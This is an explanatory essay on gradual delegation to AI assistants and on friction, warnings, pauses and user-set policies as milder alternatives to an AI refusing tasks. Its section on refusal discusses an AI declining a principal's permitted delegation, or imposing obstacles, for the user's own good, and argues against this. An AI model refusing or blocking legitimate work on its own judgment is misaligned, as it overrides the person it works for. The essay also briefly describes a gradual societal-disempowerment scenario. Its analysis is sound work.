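# Friction, warnings and prompted reflection as alternatives to an AI refusing delegation

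## What problem is friction meant to solve?

People tend to hand work to AI systems a little at a time. Someone asks for a draft, later for a finished message, and later still for a decision, basing each request on how well the last one went. In this stepwise delegation, people judge each step on its own and can end up with a level of overall reliance they never chose. Cumulative dependence is how much a person now relies on the AI across all the earlier steps, including for anything they could no longer do without it. An AI that detects such dependence could refuse the next task, or it could respond more mildly by adding friction, which means deliberately requiring extra time, effort or attention before an action that stays available.

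### A year of small requests

In an invented example, the owner of a nine-person firm that sells parts for commercial kitchens starts using an AI assistant in January. At first it drafts replies to customers, and she reads and sends each one herself. By April she is changing only a word or two per email, so she lets the AI send them. In July she lets it set prices, because it already handles every enquiry and has a record of which quotes customers accepted, and because the price list was taking up her Sunday evenings. In November the firm's main supplier raises its rates. The AI finds a cheaper supplier within the hour, and from then on it chooses the suppliers as well.

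One by one, the requests are hard to fault. Each saves her time from the first day, each follows months of good results, and she could switch any of them off. By December, though, the same system writes to the customers, decides what they pay and decides whom the firm buys from. She can't explain why a given valve costs what it does. She no longer knows anyone at the suppliers, and if the service went down for a week she would struggle to quote for a job. At no point did she decide to run the firm like this. She decided, several times, that the next arrangement was a bit better than the present one. (She may be perfectly happy with the result, which is part of what makes the problem awkward.)

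Some users already hand more work to AI over time. Scott Bell, a bankruptcy lawyer, first saw AI as a useful assistant for jobs like drafting and summarising. He then let AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, handle client intake and judge which emails were urgent. The agents sometimes asked clients follow-up questions without his immediate involvement, according to Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents*, which retells a New York Times story. Bell thinks the benefits have outweighed the risks so far. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy.

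What the owner did in December was still unusual in early 2026. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* gives results from 1,256 participants in the bank's own small-business programme: 93% reported a positive effect from AI, but only 14% were fully integrating it into core operations.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a sharper version of her predicament. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The device has 1001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. It starts at 0. At the beginning of each week he may try out and compare any settings he likes, after which the dial returns to where it was. He may then leave it there or advance it by one setting, earning $10,000 for each advance. He may advance only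 once a week and may never go back.

At that pace he reaches the last setting in a little over nineteen years, with $10 million. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) explains that he is by then in so much pain that he would return all the money to have the device turned off.

What makes this a puzzle is that he seems to make no mistake on the way. For any setting *n*, he has good reason to prefer *n* + 1, which feels the same and comes with another $10,000. He also has good reason to prefer 0 to 1000. His preferences therefore run in a circle, and they do so without any ignorance on his part, since the weekly trials let him feel exactly what awaits him. White adds that if someone offered the man a single choice between two neighbouring settings, with no series to follow, he could reasonably take the higher one wherever on the dial it lay. The trouble is only in the repetition. White's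 everyday example is a doughnut shop on the way to the train, where one more doughnut makes practically no difference to his health however many he has already eaten. (Quinn's own answer was that the man should settle on a stopping point at the start and keep to it; White holds him to the plan he could reasonably have made, even if he never made one.)

Much of this applies to delegation. The owner immediately sees the hours each step saves, but the loss (a week without practice at pricing, one more supplier she has never spoken to) is too small to notice. She also compares each step with her most recent arrangement. In July she compared AI pricing with a firm where the AI already sent the emails, not with the firm she ran in January. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a related point about AI systems that can only talk. Such a system gains influence as its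 user stops second-guessing it, so even if a check at launch finds that no single answer can do much harm, that will change with use. The owner let the AI send emails because of the drafts she had read, but by November she was reading hardly any.

The ban on going back carries over less well. The owner can cancel her subscription tomorrow, and how much that helps depends on what she can still do the day after. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this with two quantities, a person's skill $\theta$ and the share $p$ of tasks that the person delegates, both between 0 and 1. Practice raises skill and delegation lets it fade. The person delegates more whenever the AI outperforms them, and less whenever it doesn't. Between the extremes, skill stands still when

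$$(1-p)(1-\theta) = \Delta\, p\,\theta,$$

where $\Delta$ sets how strongly skill fades without use. Suppose the person is exactly as good as the AI, with both at 0.5, and $\Delta = 2$. The two sides then balance at $p = 1/3$. Someone who starts at that skill and delegates less than a third of the work drifts towards full skill and no delegation. Someone who delegates more than a third drifts the other way, until they delegate everything and have lost the skill. A better AI lowers the threshold.

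Huang and Vishnoi mean their model to show a pattern, not to fit real people, and the one-third figure is not advice. In their model, unlike Quinn's, recovery is possible early on and gets harder later. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which recovery from complete dependence is possible but extremely slow, because learning builds on existing skill and a completely dependent person has almost none. A firm, unlike a lone learner, can also recover by hiring a buyer who still knows the trade.

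Quinn sets up his case so that 1000 is worse than 0, but the owner may not be worse off in December, when the firm may be more profitable and she has her Sundays back. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars and gain GPS. It does not count this as disempowering, because it holds that losing a skill matters only when a person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. The owner might not miss working on price lists, or she might find that pricing was how she knew what was going on in her market.

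The steps in delegation also differ in kind, unlike those on Quinn's dial, which are all alike. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, classes drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible. The change in April was therefore a natural place for a pause. However, the owner is worse off than the self-torturer in one respect, because she can't briefly try out three years of dependence the way he can try setting 1000 in any week.

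### From one firm to a society

Something like the owner's year could also happen to whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover or any AI scheming for power. In their account, these systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so cannot neglect them for long. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that need. Firms and governments then hand over more and more decisions, such as the choice of suppliers, because those who hold back lose ground to rivals. Losses in one area spread to others, since a company that no longer depends on people can still lobby the state that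 is supposed to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could be effectively irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic means to restore it, which excludes dependence and temporary delegation.

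One firm's purchasing is a long way from that, but the same definition of control works at either scale. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that a person can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. By this definition, the owner can give up control of individual prices and still control the firm, provided she can tell when it is going off course and can do something about it. An AI concerned about her dependence should probably watch those two abilities more than the number of tasks she has handed over.

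### Why a refusal fits badly

A refusal responds to a single request, but no single request in the owner's year is the harmful one. Suppose the AI declines to choose suppliers in November. Its reason would have to be that it already handles her emails and prices, because the same request on its own in January would have been fine. She could fairly ask why it refuses at that point, and she could get around the refusal by asking for a shortlist and then a ranking of the shortlist. If the AI refuses earlier, say when she wants it to send emails, it turns down something nearly harmless because of a guess about what she will ask for in the autumn. White notes that the best advice for the self-torturer may be to pick a stopping point more or less at random within an acceptable range. A person can reasonably set an arbitrary limit for herself, but it is much harder to defend a tool setting one for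 her.

She is also entitled to delegate. She is the principal, the person the AI acts for, and she decides how much of her own business to handle herself. Sharma and colleagues, who worry about disempowerment more than most, do not consider deference a problem in itself. They warn that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even if the aim is to help. Refusing to help her for the sake of her independence comes close to this. Refusal would probably achieve little anyway, since another provider's tool will accept the task.

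That doesn't mean the AI should simply carry on. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and felt the words were not their own. The study looked at single conversations, and the problems were concentrated in private matters such as relationships, so it can't show how often a business owner gradually becomes dependent on the AI. But it gives a reason to doubt that her satisfaction at each step is enough to justify carrying on.

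### Four softer responses

That leaves responses which keep the next step open to her. Four recur in what follows, and they act on different things.

Disclosure informs the user how much she has already delegated before she delegates more. The AI might say, "Since January I have taken over your customer emails and your prices, and you last changed one of my prices in September." An ordinary warning concerns the task at hand, whereas disclosure covers the total, which a person who judges each step separately never looks at. Disclosure also requires a record that goes back months, which an assistant that starts every conversation afresh does not have.

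Asking for a pause puts time between the user's wish to delegate and the decision, without adding new facts or rules. The AI might say, "I can take over the choice of suppliers, but would you sleep on it and confirm on Monday?" The delay can also come after the decision, as a period in which the user can cancel the delegation. Tomašev and colleagues want this general kind of friction to depend on the stakes, so that routine work runs smoothly and uncertain or critical work requires more from the human, because people who get too many approval requests stop reading them.

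A delegation policy is a rule that the principal sets in advance about what the AI may take over, on what terms and up to what limit. The AI prompts her to write one by asking, "Before I start on suppliers, which decisions should always come back to you, and above what sum?" Because she sets the limits herself, the objection to the tool setting them no longer applies. The AI can then compare later requests with a policy she set when she wasn't considering any particular request. This approach is the closest of the four to what Quinn recommended for the man with the dial.

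In a skill check-in, the person occasionally does some of the delegated work unaided, to stay in practice or to find out whether they still can. The AI might ask: "Would you price this week's quotes yourself, so that we can compare your figures with mine?" Tomašev and colleagues suggest something similar for workplaces, where a system would occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have sent to an AI, and accept the small loss of efficiency. For the owner, the check-in also partly serves the purpose of the self-torturer's weekly trials, because it lets her feel the difference between January and now. It takes the most effort from her of the four, and it is the only one that directly maintains her ability to take the work back.

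## How could a warning, a pause or a question change a decision to delegate?

The reason the owner keeps saying yes determines which of the four responses would help her. She may lack a fact, or have it but never look at it. She may give too much weight to this week, misjudge what she will want next year, or be unable to see that far ahead.

### Facts she lacks and facts she skips

Missing information is the easiest problem to fix. The owner doesn't realise that she last changed a price in September, and when the AI tells her, she decides differently. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) cites a study in which Liebman and Luttmer taught older workers how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later. Labour supply rose by four percentage points in the following year.

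A pension office can calculate that increase exactly. The owner's AI can count the jobs it has taken over, but its records don't show how well she would now price a quote without it. Disclosure alone therefore leaves her guessing how much of that skill she has lost.

Inattention is different, because the fact is already available. If the AI keeps a log of every price it sets and she never opens it, a second copy won't help, but a short interruption while she is deciding might, in a form she can't skim. The amount of friction matters. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an inverted U in earlier work on pauses and clarifying questions in conversation, where too little friction left users skimming and too much became a burden. Frequent prompts also lead to habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that is repeated and usually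 harmless.

### The pull of the present

Present bias is an extra preference for whatever happens now, on top of the ordinary tendency to value later things somewhat less. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, set out the usual formula. Seen from period $t$, a stream of future benefits and costs $u$ is worth

$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k \ge 1} \delta^k u_{t+k}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and $\beta$ is an extra discount factor applied to all future payoffs. When $\beta = 1$, there is no present bias.

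Suppose a new delegation gives the owner a benefit of 1 today and a loss of $L$ later. If $\delta$ is close to 1 and $\beta = 0.7$, she accepts whenever 1 exceeds $0.7L$, which means she tolerates losses of up to about 1.43. If she is asked in December about an arrangement that would start in March, she discounts the benefit and the loss by the same factor, so she rejects any loss above 1.

It therefore matters whether the pause comes before or after she decides. If she agrees today and the AI starts in two weeks, the saving is no longer immediate, so the bias doesn't affect her decision. If the AI instead asks her to sleep on it and confirm on Monday, the saving will be immediate when she decides, and the bias will affect her again. The request may still change her decision, but only by making her think.

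Small biases also add up. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine data that record a month's behaviour as the sum of thirty daily decisions, each slightly biased towards the present. An economist who treated the month as one decision would infer enormous impatience, and would then misjudge how the same person trades off today against a month from now. This is a reason to occasionally ask the owner a broad question, such as how much of the business she wants to run herself, as well as a narrow one each time she delegates.

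Whether she would welcome a delegation policy depends on how well she knows herself. In this literature, a "sophisticated" person foresees her own bias and so has a reason to restrict her later choices, while a "naive" person expects each month to take the pricing back the next. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that models that assume at least some naivety tend to explain behaviour better. If they are right, many of the people who would gain most from a policy won't think of writing one, so the AI would have to suggest it.

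They also recommend judging people's welfare with $\beta$ set to 1, which means favoring their long-run preferences over their preferences at the moment of choice. Economists haven't agreed on this standard, so an AI that adopts it takes a position on which of the owner's preferences count.

### Next year's wants

Someone with no present bias at all can still go wrong by assuming that she will feel next year much as she feels now. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this projection bias. People usually know which way their tastes will change, they argue, but underestimate how far. If $u(c,s)$ is the value of an experience $c$ to a person in state $s$, then someone now in state $s'$ predicts

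$$\tilde{u}(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s').$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the prediction is right, and with $\alpha = 1$ she expects to feel exactly as she does today.

Suppose the AI service is down for a week. The harm to an owner who has kept in practice is 2, and the harm to the same owner after two years without practice is 10. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, then while she is still in practice she predicts that the later outage would do a harm of 6. She sees that dependence will make an outage worse, but she underestimates the harm by 4.

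Loewenstein and colleagues draw on an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers who had just eaten and would get the snack when they were usually full, 26% picked something unhealthy. Among those who were hungry and expected to be hungry, 78% did. Among those who had just eaten but expected to be hungry, 56% did, so they allowed for their future hunger, but not enough.

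Habits are closer to the owner's case. Loewenstein and colleagues report that among American high-school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day, 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, and 42% were. They add that over-optimism about self-control may explain part of this. In their model of habit formation, people also plan to limit their consumption and then, under plausible assumptions, revise the plan upwards as they get used to consuming more. An owner who means to delegate only emails could likewise decide to delegate more as they get used to it.

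Loewenstein and colleagues see cooling-off laws, which let buyers cancel within a few days, as one remedy. A delay makes sense when a mood drives the decision, since a customer who was excited on Saturday may be calm by Wednesday. But dependence builds over months, and after a weekend's wait the owner can still price a valve herself, so she hasn't yet experienced losing that skill. A question that makes her picture her later self is more likely to help. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson got healthy people to think harder about how people adapt, which brought their predictions about life with a serious illness closer to patients' own reports.

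That result is awkward because the healthy people had been too gloomy. In an earlier study, healthy people predicted that their quality of life on dialysis would be 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients reported 0.56. An honest question about next year might lead the owner to realize that she would mind her dependence less than she fears, and then to delegate more.

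Projection bias also gives an AI a reason to be careful about repeating its offers. Loewenstein and colleagues show that when buying is harder to reverse than not buying, repeated chances to buy lead people to buy too much, because one unusually keen day is enough. If an AI offers every week to take over the suppliers, she might accept just because a supplier was rude to her that week. The AI can avoid this by not repeating the offer, which takes none of her time.

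### Seeing the future dimly

Gabaix and Laibson show how a perfectly patient person can look impatient. In their model, people get a noisy impression of a future event and temper it with what such events are usually like. The further off the event, the noisier the impression and the more they fall back on the usual case. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay $t$, the average estimate of an event whose true value is $u$ is

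$$\mu + D(t)(u-\mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_u^2)\,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the usual value, $\sigma_u^2$ measures how much such events vary, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise added per unit of delay. The factor $D(t)$ falls with time like a discount factor, although nobody in the model cares less about the future.

In their example, a driver spots a pothole ahead. Steering round it means a loss of 2 and hitting it a loss of 4, but most potholes are small and the usual loss from hitting one is 1. With a noise variance of 9 and a variance of 1 among potholes, the average driver expects a loss of only 1.3, carries on and hits it. If a second look cut the noise variance to 1, she would expect a loss of 2.5 by the same formula and steer away.

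Most of the software the owner has handed work to has been harmless, so she is inclined to judge this arrangement harmless too. Gabaix and Laibson predict that people act more patiently when they have time to think, experience of similar choices, or a lot at stake. On their account, sleeping on the decision can help, provided that she thinks about suppliers before Monday. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) ran experiments on waiting and concluded that targeted thinking about the choice can explain their results, but present bias can't.

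People with noisy foresight forecast poorly but don't lack willpower, so they don't want to restrict their later choices. They might well ignore a suggestion to write a delegation policy but respond to a good description of what next year could look like. Clearer foresight won't necessarily make them more cautious, because someone who starts with an exaggerated fear of AI will delegate more to it after reflection.

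### When there is no mistake to correct

Often the user is making no mistake by her own standards, although all of this assumes that she is. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models a student who can write an essay or delegate it to an AI. The less the student values the knowledge gained from writing, the more attractive delegating becomes. In some cases the student sensibly submits a worse essay than they would have written, because they value the time and effort saved more than the lost quality. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result for employees. Workers who are bad at checking AI output may delegate too much from their employer's point of view while choosing rationally from their own.

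A reminder takes up a few seconds and doesn't help either of them. The employer may need to change what it rewards, and the student may not care much about essays.

### Thirty small steps

A simple invented model shows how the form of a prompt can determine whether it works. The owner gains 1 from each step, meaning each further thing she delegates. Her total loss from dependence after $n$ steps is $0.05n^2$, so step $n$ alone adds a loss of $0.1n - 0.05$, which is tiny at first and rises steadily. She notices the loss from a single step only when it is above 3.

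| Steps taken | Total benefit | Total loss | Net value | Loss from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | −15 | 2.95 |

She should stop after step 10, with a net gain of 5, because step 11 brings a loss of 1.05 and a gain of only 1. But she doesn't notice a loss of 1.05, so she continues. She stops after step 30, because step 31 would bring a loss of 3.05, and by then she has a net loss of 15. With these numbers, present bias alone would do much less damage. If she noticed every loss but discounted it with $\beta = 0.7$, she would stop after step 14 with a net gain of 4.2.

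The crudest form of friction puts the same small burden before every step, such as a confirmation screen. If the burden is 0.5, each step still seems to bring in 0.5, so she again goes on to step 30. The screens add 15 to her loss, and she ends up at −30. If the burden is 1.2, she doesn't take even the first step and misses the 5 she could have gained. No uniform burden stops her at step 10, because step 10 looks the same to her as step 1.

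Suppose instead that the AI shows her the running total every five steps. She sees 3.75 at step 5, 5 at step 10 and 3.75 at step 15. She can see from the drop that the last five steps made her worse off, so she stops, or goes back to step 10 if she still can. Even if she doesn't go back, she finishes 18.75 better off than with no prompt. The AI needs to show the earlier totals beside the new one, because 3.75 alone doesn't show whether the total is rising or falling.

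Friction that rises with the total can also stop her in the right place, but it may use up what she gained. If the friction before each step equals the loss she fails to notice, she stops at step 10, but by then friction has taken 5 from her and left none of her gain. It would be better to have no friction for the first ten steps and friction of 1.1 before each later one, which also stops her at step 10 but leaves her gain intact. However, someone has to know roughly where step 10 is. So friction helps her only if it makes her compare the whole series with where she started, or if it grows as her dependence grows.

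The model oversimplifies by giving every step the same value. Real steps vary, and adding the same friction to each would at least deter her from the trivial ones. The model also treats the loss as a known number, but neither she nor the AI knows it in practice, so a statement of the total may need to be based on a skill check-in. Finally, it keeps the benefit of each step at 1 however much skill she loses.

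In Huang and Vishnoi's model, that benefit does depend on skill, and they find that uniform friction helps. They add a constant to the perceived cost of using the AI, so people decide how much to delegate as if the AI were less capable. In the earlier case, with both skills at 0.5, adding 0.11 makes the AI as attractive as one with a skill of 0.4. By their equations, this moves that person's tipping point from a third of the work to more than 42%. The friction works because the AI's advantage is slight near the tipping point, so a small change can reverse the drift, whereas in the thirty-step model the advantage always looks like 1. Uniform friction should therefore have the most effect where the AI is only a little better than the person, and it will probably have less as AI systems improve.

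### When an interruption pays for itself

Even a well-designed prompt takes time, and most delegations are fine. A simple rule is to interrupt when

$$m \times r \times L > c,$$

where $m$ is the chance that the user is making a mistake, $r$ the chance that the prompt corrects it, $L$ the loss avoided if it does, and $c$ the cost of interrupting. Say there is a one-in-five chance that handing over the suppliers is a mistake, a prompt would correct three such mistakes in ten, and the mistake would cost the owner ten hours of work. The prompt is then worth 36 minutes to her on average. If it takes five minutes, the AI should interrupt. For a routine email with a 2% chance of a mistake costing half an hour, the same prompt is worth about eleven seconds.

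The classic source for this kind of reasoning is Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He built it into LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted a meeting scheduled, then picked the option with the highest expected value: do nothing, ask, or go ahead. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. Invented values show how this works:

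| | User wants it | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Go ahead | 1 | 0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing when the probability is below one third, ask when it is between one third and three quarters, and act when it is higher. Horvitz points out that the thresholds shift with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the program should then be surer before it acts.

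For dependence, the question becomes how likely the owner would be to want to stop after reflection, and false alarms start to matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 delegations are mistakes, and a detector flags 40 of them along with 95 sound delegations. If each mistake wastes ten hours and the prompts lead people to correct three in ten of those flagged, they save 120 hours. The 135 interruptions take about 11 hours. If people also abandon one in ten of the flagged sound delegations, each of which would have saved four hours, they lose another 38 hours. That leaves a net saving of about 71 hours. A worse detector that flags 380 sound delegations saves the same 120 hours, but people lose 35 hours to interruptions and 152 to abandoned sound delegations, for a net loss of 67 hours. Both detectors would pass the simple rule, because it doesn't count the time lost when a warning puts people off a useful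 delegation.

False alarms can also lower $r$. In the supplier example, a five-minute prompt stops being worthwhile once it corrects fewer than about one mistake in 24. LookOut had an advantage because it could learn from whether the user then opened the calendar. An AI that warns about dependence may not find out for years, or ever, whether it was right.

An AI following this rule can also repeat the owner's error. At step 11 of the thirty-step model, going ahead sets her back only 0.05. Suppose a prompt is sure to concern a real mistake, has an even chance of correcting it, and itself sets her back 0.5. An AI that counts only the loss from the next step will first interrupt at step 21, by which time she has lost everything she gained. An AI that counts the losses from all the remaining steps will interrupt at step 11, because stopping then would save her 20. The AI therefore has to count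 the loss from carrying on as she has been, not just the loss from one more request.

### "Positive friction"

Designers were adding useful obstacles to software well before anyone applied the idea to AI dependence. In *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, Chen and Schmidt (2024) offered an early framework for these obstacles. They sort friction by whether it holds back or stimulates an action, and by whether it serves a goal the person already has or opens up possibilities the person hadn't considered. The four combinations are saving people from themselves, questioning assumptions, prompting action, and prioritizing exploration over efficiency. A waiting period belongs to the first group, and a message that interrupts automatic behavior belongs to the second.

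The owner's four responses fit Chen and Schmidt's framework fairly easily. A pause and a delegation policy would save her from herself, disclosure would lead her to question her assumptions, and a skill check-in would prompt action. Chen and Schmidt suggest using the framework to describe the friction a product already has, diagnose where more is needed, and come up with new designs. It covers interventions as different as a pop-up about pronouns and the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. The framework sorts ideas but doesn't predict how much friction will work, and Chen and Schmidt warn that more friction is not always better.

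Later work is more specific. Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, define positive friction in dialogue as deliberately slowing the interaction for long-term benefit, and accept that users may find it intrusive. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) sorts designs from 24 recent papers by what they change in the interaction. One group requires users to supply their own reasoning or judgment. The central difficulty, according to *Who Thinks First?* (2026), is that a constraint that gets people to engage can also merely delay them.

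People also find ways round friction they don't want. Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while Autosteer was on, but Chen and Schmidt report that some drivers fooled the sensor with weights or oranges. *Drag or Traction* (2026), which gave designers deliberately awkward AI output to work with, found that the users who most needed friction were the least likely to accept it. One participant, who had copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, rejected the friction outright. The people most likely to be making a mistake may therefore also be the ones a prompt is least likely to correct.

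## How much do prompts and small obstacles change behaviour outside AI?

The supplier example assumed that a prompt would correct three mistakes in ten. That figure was invented, and trials outside AI suggest it was too high. For two decades, researchers have tested changes to choice architecture, which is how a form, shop or app presents people's options, including their order, the default and any delay. A nudge is a change that forbids no options and barely changes financial incentives.

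### The average nudge

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies covering about 2.1 million people. After a correction to the data, the average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the nudged and control groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. At a *d* of 0.43, a randomly chosen nudged person has about a 67% chance of scoring above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

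Small studies in the pool tended to report larger effects than big ones. This suggests publication bias, where trials that find an effect are more likely to be published than trials that don't. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of this bias, and the effect fell to 0.04, or a chance of about 52%. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got estimates between −0.01 and 0.08.

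The title of Maier and colleagues' paper slightly overstates their results. In their main analysis, the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect rose to 0.11, and the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one.

Most later syntheses have also found that the average effect shrinks after correction. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and training in decision skills, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026), the average effect on environmental behaviour fell from 0.093 to zero. The size of the correction depends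 heavily on the method, though. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the models that rely on small studies reporting bigger effects, the data no longer favoured either an effect or no effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in a 2025 synthesis by Hu and colleagues, where an average of 0.27 became 0.29 under one correction and 0.004 under another.

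Some nudges can also work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the estimates Mertens and colleagues collected are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, and researchers must have left most of those failures unpublished. The same data also fit an explanation in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. Among nudges that work as intended, the average effect is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on which model is fitted.

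That is more useful for choosing among nudges that researchers have already tested than for designing a new one, because the designer doesn't know where in the distribution its effect will fall. Some of the large effects also come from odd sources. The largest in the pool, a *d* of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served larger portions of pasta on some days, which has little in common with showing a warning message. Everyone who cleared their plate got the same score, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated *d*. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

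### 8.7 points or 1.4

Two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies, gave DellaVigna and Linos the results of every trial they had run. This let the pair avoid much of the guesswork about missing studies in *RCTs to scale* (2022). They compared 126 of those trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 from academic journals. They measured effects in percentage points, as the share of nudged people who did something minus the share of the control group who did.

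In the studies published in journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points, from 26.0% to 34.7%. In the nudge units' complete records, the increase was 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2% to 18.6%. These results suggest that a nudge changes what about one person in 11 does in the journal studies, and one in 71 in the nudge units' records.

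Sample size explains much of this. In the 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that the typical treatment group had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the nudge units. A typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, which implies that a result had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 1.4 points, a trial could reach that threshold only if chance roughly tripled the measured effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that an academic trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. Academic trials with large samples found effects of around 1 point, similar to those in the nudge units.

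The working paper concluded that selective publication could account for the whole gap between the academics' results and the nudge units'. The final version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. A line of text from an AI is probably closer to an email, though a chatbot that can answer questions about its warning may be more effective than a letter.

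Neither average includes defaults, which the nudge units were rarely allowed to change. DellaVigna and Linos therefore think 1.4 points is probably a lower bound on what behavioural science can do.

### Changing when and where

Part of the remaining gap comes from what researchers count. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) followed up a large trial in which UCLA Health, a Californian health provider, sent patients text reminders about COVID-19 vaccination. Within four weeks, the reminders had raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. The gain in vaccinations anywhere in California was 1.0 point over the same four weeks and 0.05 points after eight weeks, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the people who responded would have been vaccinated anyway, either somewhere else or later.

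A prompt about delegation could easily produce the same illusion. Suppose the owner sees a warning on Monday and decides not to hand over the suppliers, but does so on Thursday or gives them to a different tool. A company that counts only the handovers cancelled in its own product during that session would record a success. To find out whether the warning reduced her dependence, it would have to check months later and include her use of other tools.

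Saccardo and colleagues also reanalysed 123 trials and found smaller effects where few people in the control group took the encouraged action. In the vaccination trials, reminders did less for patients who had skipped recent flu jabs. The researchers argue that light prompts help people get past small obstacles, such as forgetting, to do something they already intend to do. Conti and colleagues reach a similar view from other research, in which a nudge's effect depended on whether people already wanted the option it favoured, and telling them about the nudge made no difference. If this holds for AI, an assistant can be open about why it is asking the owner to pause, but the prompt will mainly help an owner who already half wants to handle the pricing herself.

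### Defaults, reminders, information and effort

Mertens and colleagues sort nudges into three groups. Information covers things like energy feedback and nutrition labels. Assistance helps people carry out an intention, for instance with reminders or commitment devices, arrangements by which people restrict their own later choices. Structure changes the options themselves, including which one takes effect if a person does nothing and how much effort each requires. Maier and colleagues give an average *d* for each group:

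| Kind of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The data count against any average effect for information and assistance, but are inconclusive for structure, where the plausible range in the main analysis is 0 to 0.43. Hu and colleagues also found a larger effect for structure (0.40) than for information (0.23), although Conti and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically reliable.

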